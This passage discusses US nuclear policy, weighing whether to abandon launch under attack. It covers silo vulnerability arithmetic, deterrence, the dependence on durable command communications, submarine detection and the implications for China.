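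Supporters of prompt launch reply that an enemy who knew the United States would wait could destroy US silo-based missiles. Attacking 400 silos with two warheads each would take 800 warheads, about half of the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads that New START allowed Russia until the treaty expired in February 2026. If eight US submarines were at sea with 80 warheads each (round numbers for illustration), 640 warheads would survive on them alone, so the attacker would still face retaliation after using about half its force.

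The military case is stronger on deterrence, because uncertainty about whether the silos will still be full helps deter an attacker. That uncertainty would largely remain if the United States changed its plans but left the missiles able to launch, since a future president could change the plans back. For the same reason, Russia and China would have little proof that anything had changed. Removing warheads from missiles would be better proof, but in a crisis both sides might race to put them back, and the side that finished first might be tempted to strike.

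Communications are the most serious difficulty with giving up prompt launch. A president who launches under attack needs the command system to work for less than half an hour, mostly before the warheads land, but one who waits needs it to work afterward, perhaps for days, and a successor may have to take over. Submarines can survive an attack and still never receive an order. The fixed transmitters that send their orders are easy to find, so relay aircraft would become even more important. This change therefore replaces some of the dependence on fast sensors with dependence on durable communications. That helps avoid false alarms, because a broken radio link can't make an attack appear to be under way, but it is worthwhile only if the government pays for the communications before it changes the plan.

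Some planners also worry that new sensors might one day find submarines. Current evidence suggests this would be very difficult. If it became easier, the United States could restore the option of a prompt launch, as long as it had kept its silos and warning satellites.

A government can abandon launch under attack unilaterally, but doing so protects only against its own mistakes. If China adopted launch under attack while the United States abandoned it, a false alarm in Beijing could still start a war. The United States would then have an interest in China's warning system working well, and in not attacking it during a conventional war.
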